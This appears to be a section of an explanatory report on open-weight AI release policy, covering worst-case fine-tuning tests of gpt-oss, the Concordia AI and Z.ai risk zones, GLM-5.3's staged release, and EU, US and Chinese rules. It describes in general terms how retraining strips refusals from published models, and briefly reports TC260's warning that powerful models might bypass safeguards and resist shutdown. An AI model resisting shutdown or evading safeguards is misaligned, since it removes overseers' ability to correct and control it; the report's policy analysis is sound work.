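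Developers probably wait less than would be best for society, because they lose customers by delaying while most of the benefit goes to other people. But waiting is pointless if a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime, unless defenders use the time to prepare. A developer also needs to wait for something specific, such as the result of a laboratory trial or a count of repaired systems, because some doubt always remains and waiting for certainty would mean never publishing.

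### Testing the worst case

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test what the model could do if someone hostile retrained it. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with closed and open-weight models.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach that level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it wasn't substantially better than the best of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision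 to publish the model.

This was a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting refusals, because refusals are so easy to remove. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case, while simulated tampering gives a closer estimate of the upper bound. That estimate is a true upper bound only if no attacker ever does better than the testers. Someone with newer methods or better tools might get more out of the same weights years later, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw them.

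The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users but can't do this with gpt-oss. A level of ability that is acceptable in o3 may therefore not be acceptable in gpt-oss. The comparison with open-weight models has the rising-baseline problem, since a slight increase in biological capability looks acceptable with each release.

The study also covered only two subjects, so it gives no estimate for fraud or harassment. And OpenAI was testing its own product, which it presumably hoped to publish. Outsiders can now repeat the tests because the weights are public, but if they found something worse, it would be too late to undo the release.

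### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework that sets stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model.
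- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without added safeguards, particularly any skill an attacker couldn't do without.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release is unacceptable when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore become acceptable once defences have improved.

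Publishing the weights makes the environment and the threats worse, so Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should reach the danger threshold at a lower level of capability. A company that hosts a model can judge it with filters and monitoring in place, but one that publishes the weights has to consider the most a well-funded group could get out of them.

The framework doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be, but the exposure factors that Anterola and colleagues assumed give a rough idea. They used 2.0 for open weights and about 0.5 for an API with safety filters, so an open-weight model would have to enable only about a quarter as much harm to add the same total. That fraction is a guess because both factors are guesses.

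After weighing the four dimensions, the developer puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has retrained for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Release in stages, restrict access, or host the model while considering publication |
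| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

The condition for the green zone is rightly demanding, because it counts modified copies as part of the release. The yellow zone is harder to make sense of because, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, many of the precautions that would normally make a yellow model tolerable stop working once its weights are public. A yellow model should therefore stay restricted until something moves it into the green zone, such as more durable safeguards or better defences. Moving it through the stages on a timetable would end the precautions without reducing the risk.

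The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A company that wanted to publish could then choose the more convenient answer. Resilience is especially hard to judge because a published model is available everywhere. A developer might reasonably think large banks were ready for it, but attackers could use it against a small hospital in a country with hardly any cyber defences.

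Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 would be a hard case, because modified copies appeared within days of its release. To place it in the green zone, Z.ai would have to argue that the risk from those copies was broadly acceptable.

### What did GLM-5.3's two weeks achieve?

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of *staged release*, in which a developer widens access gradually. Vetted security partners got the model first, and everyone else could download the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

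Early testers can find faults while the developer can still fix them. Z.ai says it strengthened the model's safeguards during the delay, and it may have, but they were still weak afterwards. Either the testing missed the problem, Z.ai couldn't fix it in time, or it chose to publish anyway. A longer delay might not have produced lasting safeguards, because people can easily remove refusals from any open-weight model.

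Defenders can also use the two weeks for repairs, but they would fix only about 10% of the vulnerable systems at the quick rate in the earlier invented example, where half of the remaining systems are repaired every three months. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to design a single patch for a serious flaw.

A developer may also learn how people misuse the model, but not from trusted security partners, who don't behave like attackers. It would learn more by hosting the model for ordinary customers for several months and studying attempts to abuse it. In the example of the value of waiting, suppose that hosting the model for three months before publication raises the benefit of a harmless model from 90 to 95, and that a dangerous model does 15 units of harm before the developer notices and withdraws it. The expected value is then 73, slightly higher than that of keeping the model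 private while testing it.

That figure assumes that the developer would cancel publication if the results called for it. If it would publish regardless of what it learned, the value falls to 13, which is worse than publishing immediately, unless defenders make good use of the delay. So a staged release is much more convincing when the developer says beforehand which results would lead it to cancel.

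### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has the most developed rules. Its AI Act partly exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but the most capable ones are still subject to safety duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", whether open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues add that under the EU's code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that retrains and republishes a model therefore has a reason to test it, but an anonymous uploader can probably ignore the rule. The EU can order a recall after a model is published, but by then a recall can't remove private copies.

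In the United States, the main binding rules come from states. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, require companies to address catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, the laws define these as risks that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As of August 2026, the federal framework for reviewing cyber risk was voluntary and did not cover open-weight models.

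Legal writers have since discussed what stronger federal action could look like. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One might be the rented computing power that people need to run the largest models. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open weights could be implemented at all.

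A licensing scheme could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. Those protections would probably mean clear criteria for granting a license and a way to challenge a refusal, both of which would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5.

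Chinese rules have mostly covered public online services inside the country, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, published a new version of its AI safety framework, in which it warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. TC260 also recommends that model providers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, name prohibited uses and tell users about the risks, but it doesn't make these steps a condition for publishing a model.

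DeepSeek's policy goes further, though it is a company promise, not a law. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own service. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publishing the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from inside the company, including the management, product and safety teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It therefore includes the danger that Z.ai and Concordia AI left out of their framework.

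Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber skills, according to the Bulgarian report. If the reduction survives retraining, people get most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones. The report also cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Outsiders have therefore had little evidence to check claims that a model's dangerous skills were reduced.

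| Place | Binding rules that affect publication | Voluntary or proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Tests, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | A code of practice that explains how to comply |
| United States | State laws on catastrophic risk | Federal cyber reviews of some closed models; proposals for export controls or licences |
| China | Mostly rules for public online services | TC260's recommendations; DeepSeek's tiers; the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework |

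None of these binding rules appears to require a developer to get a government's permission before publishing weights. In all three places the developer largely makes the final decision, even though it gains from publishing and other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong. A stricter rule in one place would also have a limited effect by itself, because a model published legally in one country can be downloaded in nearly all the others the same day.
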